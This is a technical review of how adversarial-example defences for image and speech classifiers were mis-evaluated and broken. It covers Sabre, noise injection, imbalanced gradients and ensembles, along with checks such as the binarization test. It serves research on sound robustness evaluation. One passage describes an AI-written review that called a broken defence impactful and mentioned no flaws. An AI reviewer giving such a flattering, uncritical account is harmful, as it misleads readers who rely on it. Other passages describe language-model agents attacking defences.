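*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference, in May 2024. The new defence, also called Sabre, combines a filter that removes parts of an input's frequency spectrum with a neural network that reconstructs the input from what is left. Diallo and Patras claimed that it protects classifiers of images, speech and other data even from white-box attacks.

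Two weeks before the conference, Nicholas Carlini, who had already broken more than 30 published defences, posted *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024). He pointed out errors in the Sabre paper's results, traced them to a bug in the evaluation code, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% by changing one line.

### Errors visible in the paper

Four of the reported results should have stopped a careful reader.

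| Reported result | Check it fails | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST digits far above chance at ε = 0.5 | The grey-image ceiling | Impossible for any model |
| Speech accuracy of 83.57% without attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD | Accuracy never rises with the budget, here from zero upwards | Impossible for one fixed model and a properly scored attack |
| An attack of 100 steps does worse than an attack of one step | Many steps against one step | Strong sign of masked gradients |
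| A baseline scores far below its known value | Agreement with earlier results | Sign of a faulty comparison |

Carlini (2024) puts Sabre's reported accuracy at ε = 0.5 at over 60% in the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The language model GPT-4, which he also had check the paper, estimated 92.66%. Both figures are far too high. Painting every image grey, which ε = 0.5 allows, would have broken at least 88% of them, because the most common digit, one, makes up only 11.35% of the MNIST test set. On the lower reading of the plot, the attack in the Sabre paper broke fewer than 40%.

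The speech result is just as odd. The defended model got 16.43% of the recordings wrong without an attack, but only 4.32% wrong under attack. The attack must therefore have corrected the model's output on at least 12.11% of the test set, or about three quarters of its errors. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence raises accuracy by removing noise from the inputs. Carlini answers that an "attack" that returns the recording unchanged would then cause more errors than the one they used, so theirs is obviously weak. His answer seems decisive. Diallo and Patras's explanation could be true if the unattacked recordings had bypassed the filter, but then the two percentages would describe different systems.

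Scoring mistakes can also produce an accuracy under attack that exceeds clean accuracy. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which studies defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, describes a problem with attacking images that the undefended model already gets wrong. A defence built to reverse attack-like changes can cause the model to classify such an image correctly for the first time, and the test then counts the image as restored. The remedy is to leave those images unaltered. Sabre also tries to undo an attacker's changes, so the same effect may have contributed to its speech result, though nobody has shown that it did. If the tester had counted every recording misclassified before the attack as an error under attack too, the reported accuracy could not have exceeded 83.57%.

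A mistake in training or running the baseline is the more plausible explanation for its low score, and it would have made Sabre look better by comparison. A stronger attack could also push an established model below its published score, but this evaluation is unlikely to have found one, because its attack was too weak to beat a grey square.

The impossible score at ε = 0.5 showed that the attack failed at that budget, but it did not prove that Sabre was weak at ε = 0.3, the usual budget for claims about MNIST. Testing that required a working attack.

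### One wrapper too many

The cause was the misuse of BPDA, a method that gives an attacker a substitute gradient when part of a defence has no usable one. The evaluation code wrapped Sabre's preprocessor in BPDA although the preprocessor was already differentiable, so the attack used an approximate gradient instead of the correct one.

A made-up filter shows how much damage this can do. Suppose it replaces two neighbouring pixel values, 118 and 120, with their average, 119, and that the classifier's loss rises by 3 for each level added to the left output and falls by 2 for each level added to the right output. The usual form of BPDA treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged. With a budget of 8 levels per pixel, it raises the left pixel to 126 and lowers the right one to 112. The average is still 119, so the classifier's input doesn't change. The true gradient accounts for the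 averaging: raising both pixels by one level raises both outputs by one level, which increases the loss by 3 − 2 = 1. The attacker should therefore raise the pixels to 126 and 128, which raises the average to 127 and increases the loss by 8.

Sabre's filter is more complicated but works on the same principle. It discards some changes, and an attack that doesn't account for the filter wastes effort on them. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and an attack with 100 steps reduced it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* confirmed what the sweep had suggested, at the budgets for which researchers normally claim robustness.

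### Three more versions

Diallo and Patras responded that their first code release was incomplete, and they published a new version, which contained a rounding step that the paper had not described. In the line of code that Carlini prints in his blog post, a parameter called eps determines how coarse the rounding is. If eps is the attacker's budget, as the name suggests, then at ε = 0.3 every pixel becomes 0 or 1, and at 8/255 every pixel is rounded to the nearest tenth.

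Such rounding has some value on MNIST, because most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white, and a black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0. In photographs, however, rounding can make the attacker's change larger. Tenths are 25.5 levels apart, so a change of 8 levels can push about 63% of evenly spread colour values across a rounding threshold. This may be why the authors told Carlini that the fix still needed adjusting for CIFAR-10.

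Taking the attacker's budget as a setting also complicates the sweep. The proof that accuracy cannot rise with the budget assumes one fixed model, but a defence with this setting is a different model at every point on the curve. (A deployed system would not know the attacker's budget.) The grey-image ceiling still holds because it applies to each model separately.

Carlini broke the new version with another one-line change, which added a wrapper where the first change had removed one. An attacker needs BPDA to handle rounding, and this time the evaluation had left it out. The unneeded wrapper and the missing one both mask the gradient and inflate the score, so even a complete set of accuracy figures could not have shown a tester whether to add the wrapper or remove it. Someone had to read the code to find that out. A sweep is still worth running first, since it takes little effort and can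 show that there is a fault to look for.

Carlini writes that he then sent the authors six emails over six weeks asking for the further fix they had mentioned, and that the conference's programme chairs could not obtain it either. He published on 6 May. The new code, a patch of about 300 lines that the paper again did not document, arrived at the end of the month. He broke it by disabling one line during the attack.

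By the last revision of the paper, on 1 July 2024, Carlini had broken four versions of the defence, the original and three successors. Reversing the direction of the attack's steps was enough to break one of the successors. PGD normally takes steps that increase the loss, so reversing them should have helped the model, but accuracy fell to 4%. A gradient that carries no information is equally useless in both directions, so this one must have carried information with the wrong sign. An accuracy of 4% is also well below the chance level of about 10%, so the attack was steering the model towards wrong answers. The usual checklists don't include running an attack backwards, but it takes only one extra run and would catch this fault.

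How much blame the authors deserve depends partly on their explanation for the missing components. They say that these were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepts that released code can contain bugs, but he thinks the two halves of the explanation conflict. If the defence works without the rounding, then the rounding cannot be what makes it work, and if the defence needs the rounding, the paper should have described it. The version without the rounding scored 0%, so the second case applies.

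The impossible numbers appear in the paper itself, so they count against it whatever code produced them. Diallo and Patras could still argue that the public code never matched the code behind their published results, so breaking one does not refute the other. That would be a fair response to the first break only. They do not appear to have published a correction or a further reply since.

### AI systems as reviewers

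The reviewers of the Sabre paper were not unusually careless. A year earlier, the same conference had accepted a paper that reported an attack success rate of only about 30% against its defence at a budget of 2.5, on a pixel scale where a budget of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other. It also claimed robustness to an attacker who overwrites the central 90% of the image, which on MNIST contains nearly the whole digit. Carlini notes that reviewers are volunteers with too much to read, which raises the question of whether software could check for impossible results like these.

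*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that in the Sabre case, GPT-4 picked out the flaws when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist. The checklist probably mattered a great deal. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, cites a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review and did better when told to look for errors.

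Later tests support this. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) inserted 145 verifiable errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two language models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with an added sentence instructing them to verify what they read. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. Providing the figures made detection worse, which matters here because Sabre's impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 appeared in a plot.

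Access to tools can also help reviewers find errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve reviewing systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found more mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to a Claude model. A reviewer who can run code could in principle repeat the sweep instead of trusting the plot, though none of these studies tested that.

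Automatic reviews can also be too favourable. An AI-written review of the conference talk on the defence by Diallo and Patras calls it "genuinely impactful and well-engineered" and mentions no problem. The review may have been based only on the talk, but it would still have misled a reader who relied on it.

### AI systems as attackers

Breaking a defence is harder than spotting an impossible number, but easier to score. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attack 75 defences. Of these, 51 are implementations from real research projects, and 24 are exercises that present known defences in readable code. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and the defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy.

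The agent works through four steps: get the defended model to run, make it differentiable, confirm with FGSM that the gradient is a useful direction, and extend the attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the preprint of March 2025, completed the first step on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. Many of the failures came before any attack began, because the code was untidy or outdated. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library. When a defence obfuscated gradients, the agents could take steps in the gradient's direction but never correctly identified a fix.

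Three of the entries are versions of Sabre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the original's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% and that of the entry labelled V3 from 87.9% to 18.6%. No agent broke V2. The only recorded attack on it, by the same model with extended reasoning, lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.2%. If V2 is the version with the rounding step, as the label suggests, the agents missed a one-line repair that Carlini had made. His breaks had been public for months, so the models' training data may have included them. This may not have helped much, because putting a published attack paper in the prompt did not significantly improve success rates.

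The conference version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher figures. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. These are the latest published results on the benchmark, but the models were more than a year old by late 2026, so current agents would presumably do better. 100% is not the right target, because some of the real defences are forms of adversarial training. A model like the one by Mądry and colleagues, which kept just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, would narrowly avoid counting as "broken" even against the best known attacks.

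Work from 2026 on other kinds of model suggests that agents have improved. In *Claudini* (2026), agents experimenting on their own wrote white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods.

AI agents now seem able to carry out a prescribed audit. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave three models a written specification, but no starting code, for testing the security of medical prediction models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs with perfect scores, and the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. However, the scores only measure agreement with reference answers that follow the same specification, and the only gradient attack it includes is FGSM. Eniolade had trained some of the target models on FGSM examples to harden them, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training can leave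 a model defenceless against PGD. An agent could therefore follow such a specification perfectly and still report a model as robust when it isn't.

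## Defences that passed the checks and were still broken

Some of Sabre's figures were impossible. Other defences had figures that looked normal and passed most or all of the checks, but a better attack then showed that they were much less robust than reported.

Most of the checks compare attacks with one another. If the same problem weakens all of them, the attacks can still rank in the right order while the measured accuracy is too high at every realistic budget.

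### Precaution or proof

The five signs and the 2019 checklist both came with warnings that passing them does not prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues also consider it necessary to attempt an adaptive attack on any proposed defence. The attacker should design the attack after the defence is complete, and design a new one if the defence changes.

Many later researchers have nevertheless treated the absence of the five signs of gradient obfuscation as evidence that a defence is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that do this.

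An earlier example is Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, who train a network to keep the internal features of different classes far apart. With adversarial training added, their CIFAR-10 model kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03. They argue that it does not mask gradients because many steps beat one, white-box attacks beat black-box attacks, and accuracy falls to 0% as the budget grows. But their PGD took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went the same way. None of the three comparisons would expose that weakness. (They also attacked the loss function they had used in training, which lowered accuracy to 44.75%, so they did not rely on the signs alone.)

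Passing the checks is weaker evidence of robustness if flawed evaluations often pass too. Suppose that one new defence in five is as robust as reported, and that sound evaluations pass 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a defence is as robust as reported from 20% to about 70% if flawed evaluations pass 10% of the time, but only to 32% if they pass half the time. One in five may be too high, since *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences.

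### Parametric noise injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add random noise inside the network, both in training and in use. In the main version, each weight v becomes

ṽ = v + α · η,

where η is a random draw with the same standard deviation as the weights in that layer. The network learns the noise level α, one number per layer, during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the noise raised a small network's accuracy under 7-step PGD from 39.14% to 45.94%.

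Rakin and colleagues report that the defence "passes each inspection item" on the list of five signs. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, which left it at 54.48%. A transfer attack on a larger network left accuracy at about 75%. Accuracy fell to 0% as the budget grew. But they seem to have marked the random sampling item as passed without drawing any samples, reasoning that PGD could already break the model at larger budgets. This misreads the check, which is about images that survive PGD at the budget under test.

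Popovic and colleagues trained new models with this kind of noise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and attacked them with 10-step PGD and five restarts. They then repeated the attack with EOT, which averages the gradient over random draws of the noise. They used 25 draws per step for ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on 100 of ImageNet's classes, and 5 for DeiT-S, a transformer trained on all 1,000.

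| Model and budget | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

At a budget of 4/255, the noise seemed to add almost 10 points to ResNet-50's accuracy, but under the better attack the noisy model was more than 6 points less accurate than the model without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of model, budget and type of noise that Popovic and colleagues tried. They did not rerun the five tests on their own models, so their counterexample relies on a pass on CIFAR-10 and a failure on ImageNet. This weakens it only slightly, because the defence is the same and PGD was also a stronger attack than FGSM in their results.

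Rakin and colleagues' own results already hinted at the problem. When they switched the noise off after training, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.45%, compared with 39.14% for ordinary adversarial training. It was also lower than with ordinary adversarial training in five of the six other networks they tested this way. The trained weights were therefore less robust than the baseline's in most of the networks, and the whole gain depended on noise being present during the attack. Rakin and colleagues concluded that masking was not the main cause of the gain, partly because accuracy stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps and stayed above the baseline's up to 100 steps.

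### Why a noisy defence can give a smooth curve

The linear classifier with ten road signs shows how noise can hide a weakness from all of these tests. Suppose its weights all have the same size and the defence draws new noise at every step. Suppose also that this noise nearly cancels out in the score but leaves the gradient's sign correct for only 60% of pixel values.

With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM moves 60% of the values 8 levels in the right direction and 40% of them 8 levels in the wrong direction, for an average gain of 1.6 levels. PGD with steps of 2 levels does better. Right steps outnumber wrong ones, so each value drifts towards the correct edge of the budget, although wrong steps still move it back at times. In the long run, a value spends 1.5 times as long at each position as at the one 2 levels behind it, so the average gain levels off at about 4.5 levels and further steps do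 not increase it.

PGD therefore gets only 56% of the effect it should. If the step size grows in proportion to the budget, the measured curve is

M(ε) = R(0.56 · ε),

which is the true curve stretched sideways. Averaging the gradient over 25 draws repairs most of the damage. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the averaged gradient has the right sign about 90% of the time, and the average gain rises to 7.7 of the 8 levels.

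| Budget (levels) | True robust accuracy | PGD | PGD averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 8 | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| 16 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 32 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 64 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 128 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

At a budget of 8 levels, plain PGD gives a measured accuracy that is 20 points too high, even though the evaluation passes these checks. Measured accuracy falls with each increase in budget. It is far below the chance level of 50% at 128 levels and reaches zero at about 161, well within the full pixel range. PGD beats FGSM, random sampling finds no adversarial examples that PGD missed, and doubling the number of steps doesn't change the result.

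The example also shows why the levelling-off after 40 steps was weak evidence. If the step size stays the same, the attack reaches a balance between right and wrong moves, and extra steps don't strengthen it, even when noisy gradients are the defence's main protection. Rakin and colleagues expected that more steps would eventually break such a defence.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list of tests. They accept that this would miss some cases. It could not help with the next case, because the models there contain no noise.

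### Imbalanced gradients

Many attacks try to increase the margin loss,

L = z_max − z_y,

where z_y is the score of the true class and z_max is the highest score among the others. The attack succeeds when L becomes positive. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the best rival's score and one that lowers the true class's score. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe what happens when the two parts point in opposite directions and the larger one leads the attack the wrong way.

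In a simple example, the input is a single value that the attacker may move by up to 2 units. At the start, the true class scores 5 and the rival class scores 2. Moving up initially lowers the true score by 3 per unit and the rival's by 1 per unit, so the margin loss rises by 2 per unit and the attack moves up. But the true score soon levels off at 3, and at the upper limit the true class still scores higher, by 3 to 0. Had the attack moved down, the true score would have levelled off at 6 while the rival's climbed to 7, producing an error. The gradient of the rival's score alone points down, so following it would have led to that error.

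No component here blocks or randomises the gradient. The gradient correctly gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the starting point, but an attack that follows it stalls without finding an adversarial example. Cross-entropy, the most common training loss, has the same problem because it also combines a term for the true class with a term for the other classes.

Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack follows one of the two parts of the margin loss for its first 20 steps, then the full loss for 80 steps. It switches to the other part at each restart. Ma and colleagues used the attack to test 17 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows the four models with the largest overestimates and, for comparison, standard adversarial training.

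| Training method | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

All four models looked at least 15 points more robust than standard adversarial training under PGD, but were about 8 to 10 points less robust under AutoAttack.

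Ma and colleagues ran all five tests on these four models, more thoroughly than Rakin and colleagues had. PGD beat FGSM on every model. With a budget of 255/255, PGD succeeded on every image. Transfer attacks succeeded on only 9% to 11% of images. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, did slightly worse than PGD. Finally, they took 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, drew 100,000 random samples around each, and found no adversarial examples.

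SPSA needs no gradient from the model, but it was not an independent test here because it maximised the same loss as an ordinary gradient attack and got stuck in the same places. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA their two-stage loss, its success rate on the adversarial interpolation model rose from 24.8% to 40.3%. Extra computation was no substitute for changing the loss, as PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts still left that model with 70.70% accuracy.

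One common cause is label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to every wrong class. This tends to even out the wrong classes' scores and leaves the true class's gradient dominant. When Ma and colleagues added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under the margin decomposition attack, accuracy fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the gain of almost 6 points under PGD was not a real gain in robustness.

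The table shows that AutoAttack beat the new attack on all four models. Ma and colleagues also built an ensemble of four attacks, but it improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.4 points on any of the 17 models. An evaluator who had used AutoAttack would have avoided the error without knowing about imbalanced gradients, though AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness by a large margin.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

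Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. They used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The result was plausible, since the best model on the *RobustBench* ranking then scored 73.71%. The 72% figure came from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points.

The defence turns each photograph into a stack of copies at four resolutions, adds noise and small random shifts, and combines class scores from many layers of the network. The combining rule, CrossMax, first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. When combining layers, it then gives each class its third-highest score across them, so an attacker who completely fools one or two layers may still not change the prediction.

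When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey image and followed CrossMax's gradient towards a chosen class, they got a picture that people could recognise. An attack with a large budget, 128/255, turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Against an ordinary network, such attacks produce what looks like noise. CrossMax's gradients evidently carried information, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded that the defence was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients".

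Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking at the small budget the claim was about. They plotted the loss around a test image and found a surface covered in sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random draws. Averaging over many draws showed a smoother large-scale shape. An attack with a large budget can follow that shape, while one confined to 8/255 has to search among the spikes.

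Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the model behind the 72% figure, so the team could not attack it. Instead, they trained a simpler version with the official code and built up their attack in stages on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Found with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
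| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With a different loss, more steps and more draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Keeping the better result from this attack and a second one reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The like-for-like fall on CIFAR-10 is therefore from about 62% to 11%, rather than from 72%.

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, then testing those examples on the real defence. Under CrossMax, a class's score depends mainly on whichever layer ranks third, and that layer can change as the image changes. Averaging gives the attacker a signal from every layer at once.

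There were warnings before anyone built this attack. Plain PGD with 500 steps already beat AutoAttack by almost 8 points on CIFAR-10. The original attack also found only 60% of the adversarial examples planted in a test that the next section explains.

### The attackers' own error

The first version of the critique, posted in November 2024, reported accuracy near zero. Fort tried to reproduce the result and found that the attack exceeded its own limit. Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph, so the total change could grow to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and the figures in the table come from their corrected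 version, in which they thank Fort for finding the bug.

Measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every altered image stays within the budget. A faulty attack can therefore make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. For the corrected version, the team saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original photographs and the original defence. Any audit could do the same with little effort.

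In the same note, Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, under attacks that stay within the limit. This does not contradict the corrected figures, which came later and are for a different model. Even 20% would be far below the 48% that the original paper claimed for that dataset.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two altered images, and most of the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. They had only a few classes to choose from, and two images cannot show how common such cases are. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found a recognisable meaning in some of the changes in their own adversarial examples, but not in others. Fort's point is a fair objection to assuming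 that changes within 8/255 never alter an image's meaning, but it doesn't restore the original claim.

### Thirteen attacks that did not fit

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already documented the pattern in these three cases in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the claimed robustness of every one. Almost all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what breaking the new one required.

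Judging by the themes that Tramèr and colleagues assign to each case, breaking twelve of the thirteen defences took an attack better suited to the defence, one that covered the whole system, concentrated on its decisive part, or used a more suitable objective. The exception was ensemble diversity, where the original attack failed mainly because it stopped too early. The table lists five of the thirteen defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

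| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over 20,000 random shifts of the image |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Below 5% | Bypassed operations that made the gradient numerically unstable |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Below 0.5% | Aimed at the internal targets that the defence uses to choose a class |
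| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients at each step instead of averaging finished attacks |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Used larger and more numerous steps, restarts and a second attack |

The basic checks would have caught some of these broken defences. Three of the thirteen papers reported attacks that failed on some inputs even with an unreasonably large or unlimited budget. One was the paper on error-correcting codes, which reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where the grey-image ceiling is about 10%. The paper had run the right check but misread the result, noting only that the curve fell quickly and calling this "crucial evidence" of "genuine robustness".

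Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores change in an unusual way. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in its original evaluation. Ordinary attacks fail against this defence for two reasons. PGD makes the network abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise moves the image back across it. The original evaluation had even combined PGD with EOT, which makes the altered image stable under noise but leaves the network abnormally confident.

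Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the target image until the network gave it nearly the same scores. The network's scores for the altered image were then as confident and as stable as those for a natural one. The paper had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Against this attack, the simpler version of the detector detected 17%, and once the attackers applied EOT to the new objective, it detected none. Popovic and colleagues propose adding EOT to a standard checklist, but that would not have exposed this defence's weakness, because the original evaluation had already used EOT with the wrong objective.

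Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The language-model agents described in the previous section have since automated part of the work.

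## Planting a known weakness to test the attack

A sweep exposes a weak attack only if the weakness distorts the curve, and the defences in the previous section show that it often doesn't. A more direct check is to run the attack on a model known to have an adversarial example for every image and count how many the attack finds. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this with a binarization test, which plants adversarial examples in the defended model itself.

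### How the binarization test works

The tester treats each test image separately. With the settings that Zimmermann and colleagues used for most defences, the steps are:

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the perturbation budget, each at least 5% short of its edge. Together with the original, these make 1,000 inner images.
2. Draw one random image from a corner of the budget, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full ε. This is the planted image.
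3. Run all 1,001 images through the defended network and record the features that its last layer receives.
4. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two answers, "inner" and "planted", and train it until it sorts all 1,001 images correctly. (If that proves impossible, skip this test image.)
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the altered network. The attack starts from the unaltered image and succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that the network labels "planted".

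The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. A perfect score is always possible, because the planted image lies within the budget and gets a different answer from the original. The earlier layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hinders the attack on the real defence should hinder it here too. Zimmermann and colleagues also scaled the new layer's outputs to the same range as the old ones, since very large or very small scores can by themselves disable an attack. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence and set the pass mark at 95%.

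A linear model shows why a good attack should find the planted image easily and random search should not. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, and the new layer's weights are all the same size, positive where the planted image raises a value and negative where it lowers one. The signs of the gradient then show which way to change every value, so a single FGSM step reaches the planted image. Random corners do as badly as random noise did in the earlier calculation, with the best of 400 typically getting only about 5% of the way to the planted image.

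A planted weakness could expose a problem that a sweep missed in the attack on the previous section's noisy defence. Plain PGD achieved only 56% of its proper effect on that defence, yet its curve fell smoothly to zero. If the noise comes from the earlier layers, plain PGD will stall 56% of the way to the planted image and may never reach the region that the network labels "planted". PGD averaged over 25 draws gets about 96% of the way.

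### Setting the difficulty

Whether those two attacks pass depends on where the boundary between the new layer's two answers lies. If the boundary is halfway to the planted image, plain PGD passes. At 80% of the way, plain PGD fails but the averaged attack passes. At 99.9%, even the averaged attack fails, although it measured the right accuracy at every budget in the earlier example.

A tester can make the test harder by moving the line towards the planted image or by adding inner images, and easier by planting more images. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. If the attack never reaches that success rate, it fails the test. Otherwise, the tester runs a random search on the version where the attack succeeded, with about as many tries as the attack makes queries. Zimmermann and colleagues used 400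 tries, half of them at corners of the budget. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy and passing it means little.

They illustrate this with the defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The original PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, a PGD variant from AutoAttack reduced it to 8.16%, and FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change, reduced it to 0.71%. As the line moved towards the planted image, the test scores of both PGD attacks fell, while FAB's stayed at 100%. The attack that did best on the test was therefore also the strongest against the real defence.

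A careless or hopeful tester could make the test too easy by adjusting it until the attack passes. A score is of little use unless the random-search result appears next to it.

### Results on thirteen published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluations of thirteen defences and on stronger attacks that had broken them. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. In the paper's detailed results, the stronger attacks pass for only seven of those eleven defences, although the abstract says that they pass.

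| Original evaluation | Stronger attack | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | k-winners-take-all, thermometer encoding, error-correcting codes, Max-Mahalanobis loss, *The Odds are Odd*, teacher-guided training, ML-LOO |
| Fails | Fails | Mustafa and colleagues' defence, mixup inference, adversarial interpolation, honeypots |
| Passes | Passes | Feature scattering, EMPIR |

An attack that fails this test can still break a defence, because every adversarial example it finds is real, but it cannot show that a defence is strong. A better attack could probably further lower the accuracy of the four defences in the middle row.

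The basic checks had not exposed two of these failures, *The Odds are Odd* and adversarial interpolation. The test would also have cast doubt on the 2024 "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, where the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples.

Nobody had yet broken two of the thirteen defences, so the test's results for these were predictions. The original attack on teacher-guided training, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 4% on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues then read the code and found a bug in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using stored averages. These averages should stay fixed once training ends, but the code kept updating them, so the model changed during the attack. With the averages frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the test score rose to 100% and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

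The other unbroken defence, ML-LOO, adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so the test needs two versions. In the regular version, the tester redraws the planted image until the detector accepts it, and the attack must find an image that gets the "planted" label and that the detector also accepts. But a detector tuned for the original task may reject hardly anything in the new one, and then an attack that makes no attempt to evade it would pass. The inverted version therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack must find such an image. An attack has to pass both versions. ML-LOO's original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

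### What a pass does not prove

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. One was of EMPIR, which combines several networks that compute at different numerical precisions. The attack in that evaluation moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot detect this mistake because its two-way classifier always starts with the right answer, which makes the predicted and true labels the same. The other evaluation was of feature scattering, for which the test was too easy. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even after Zimmermann and colleagues raised the number of inner images to 9,999.

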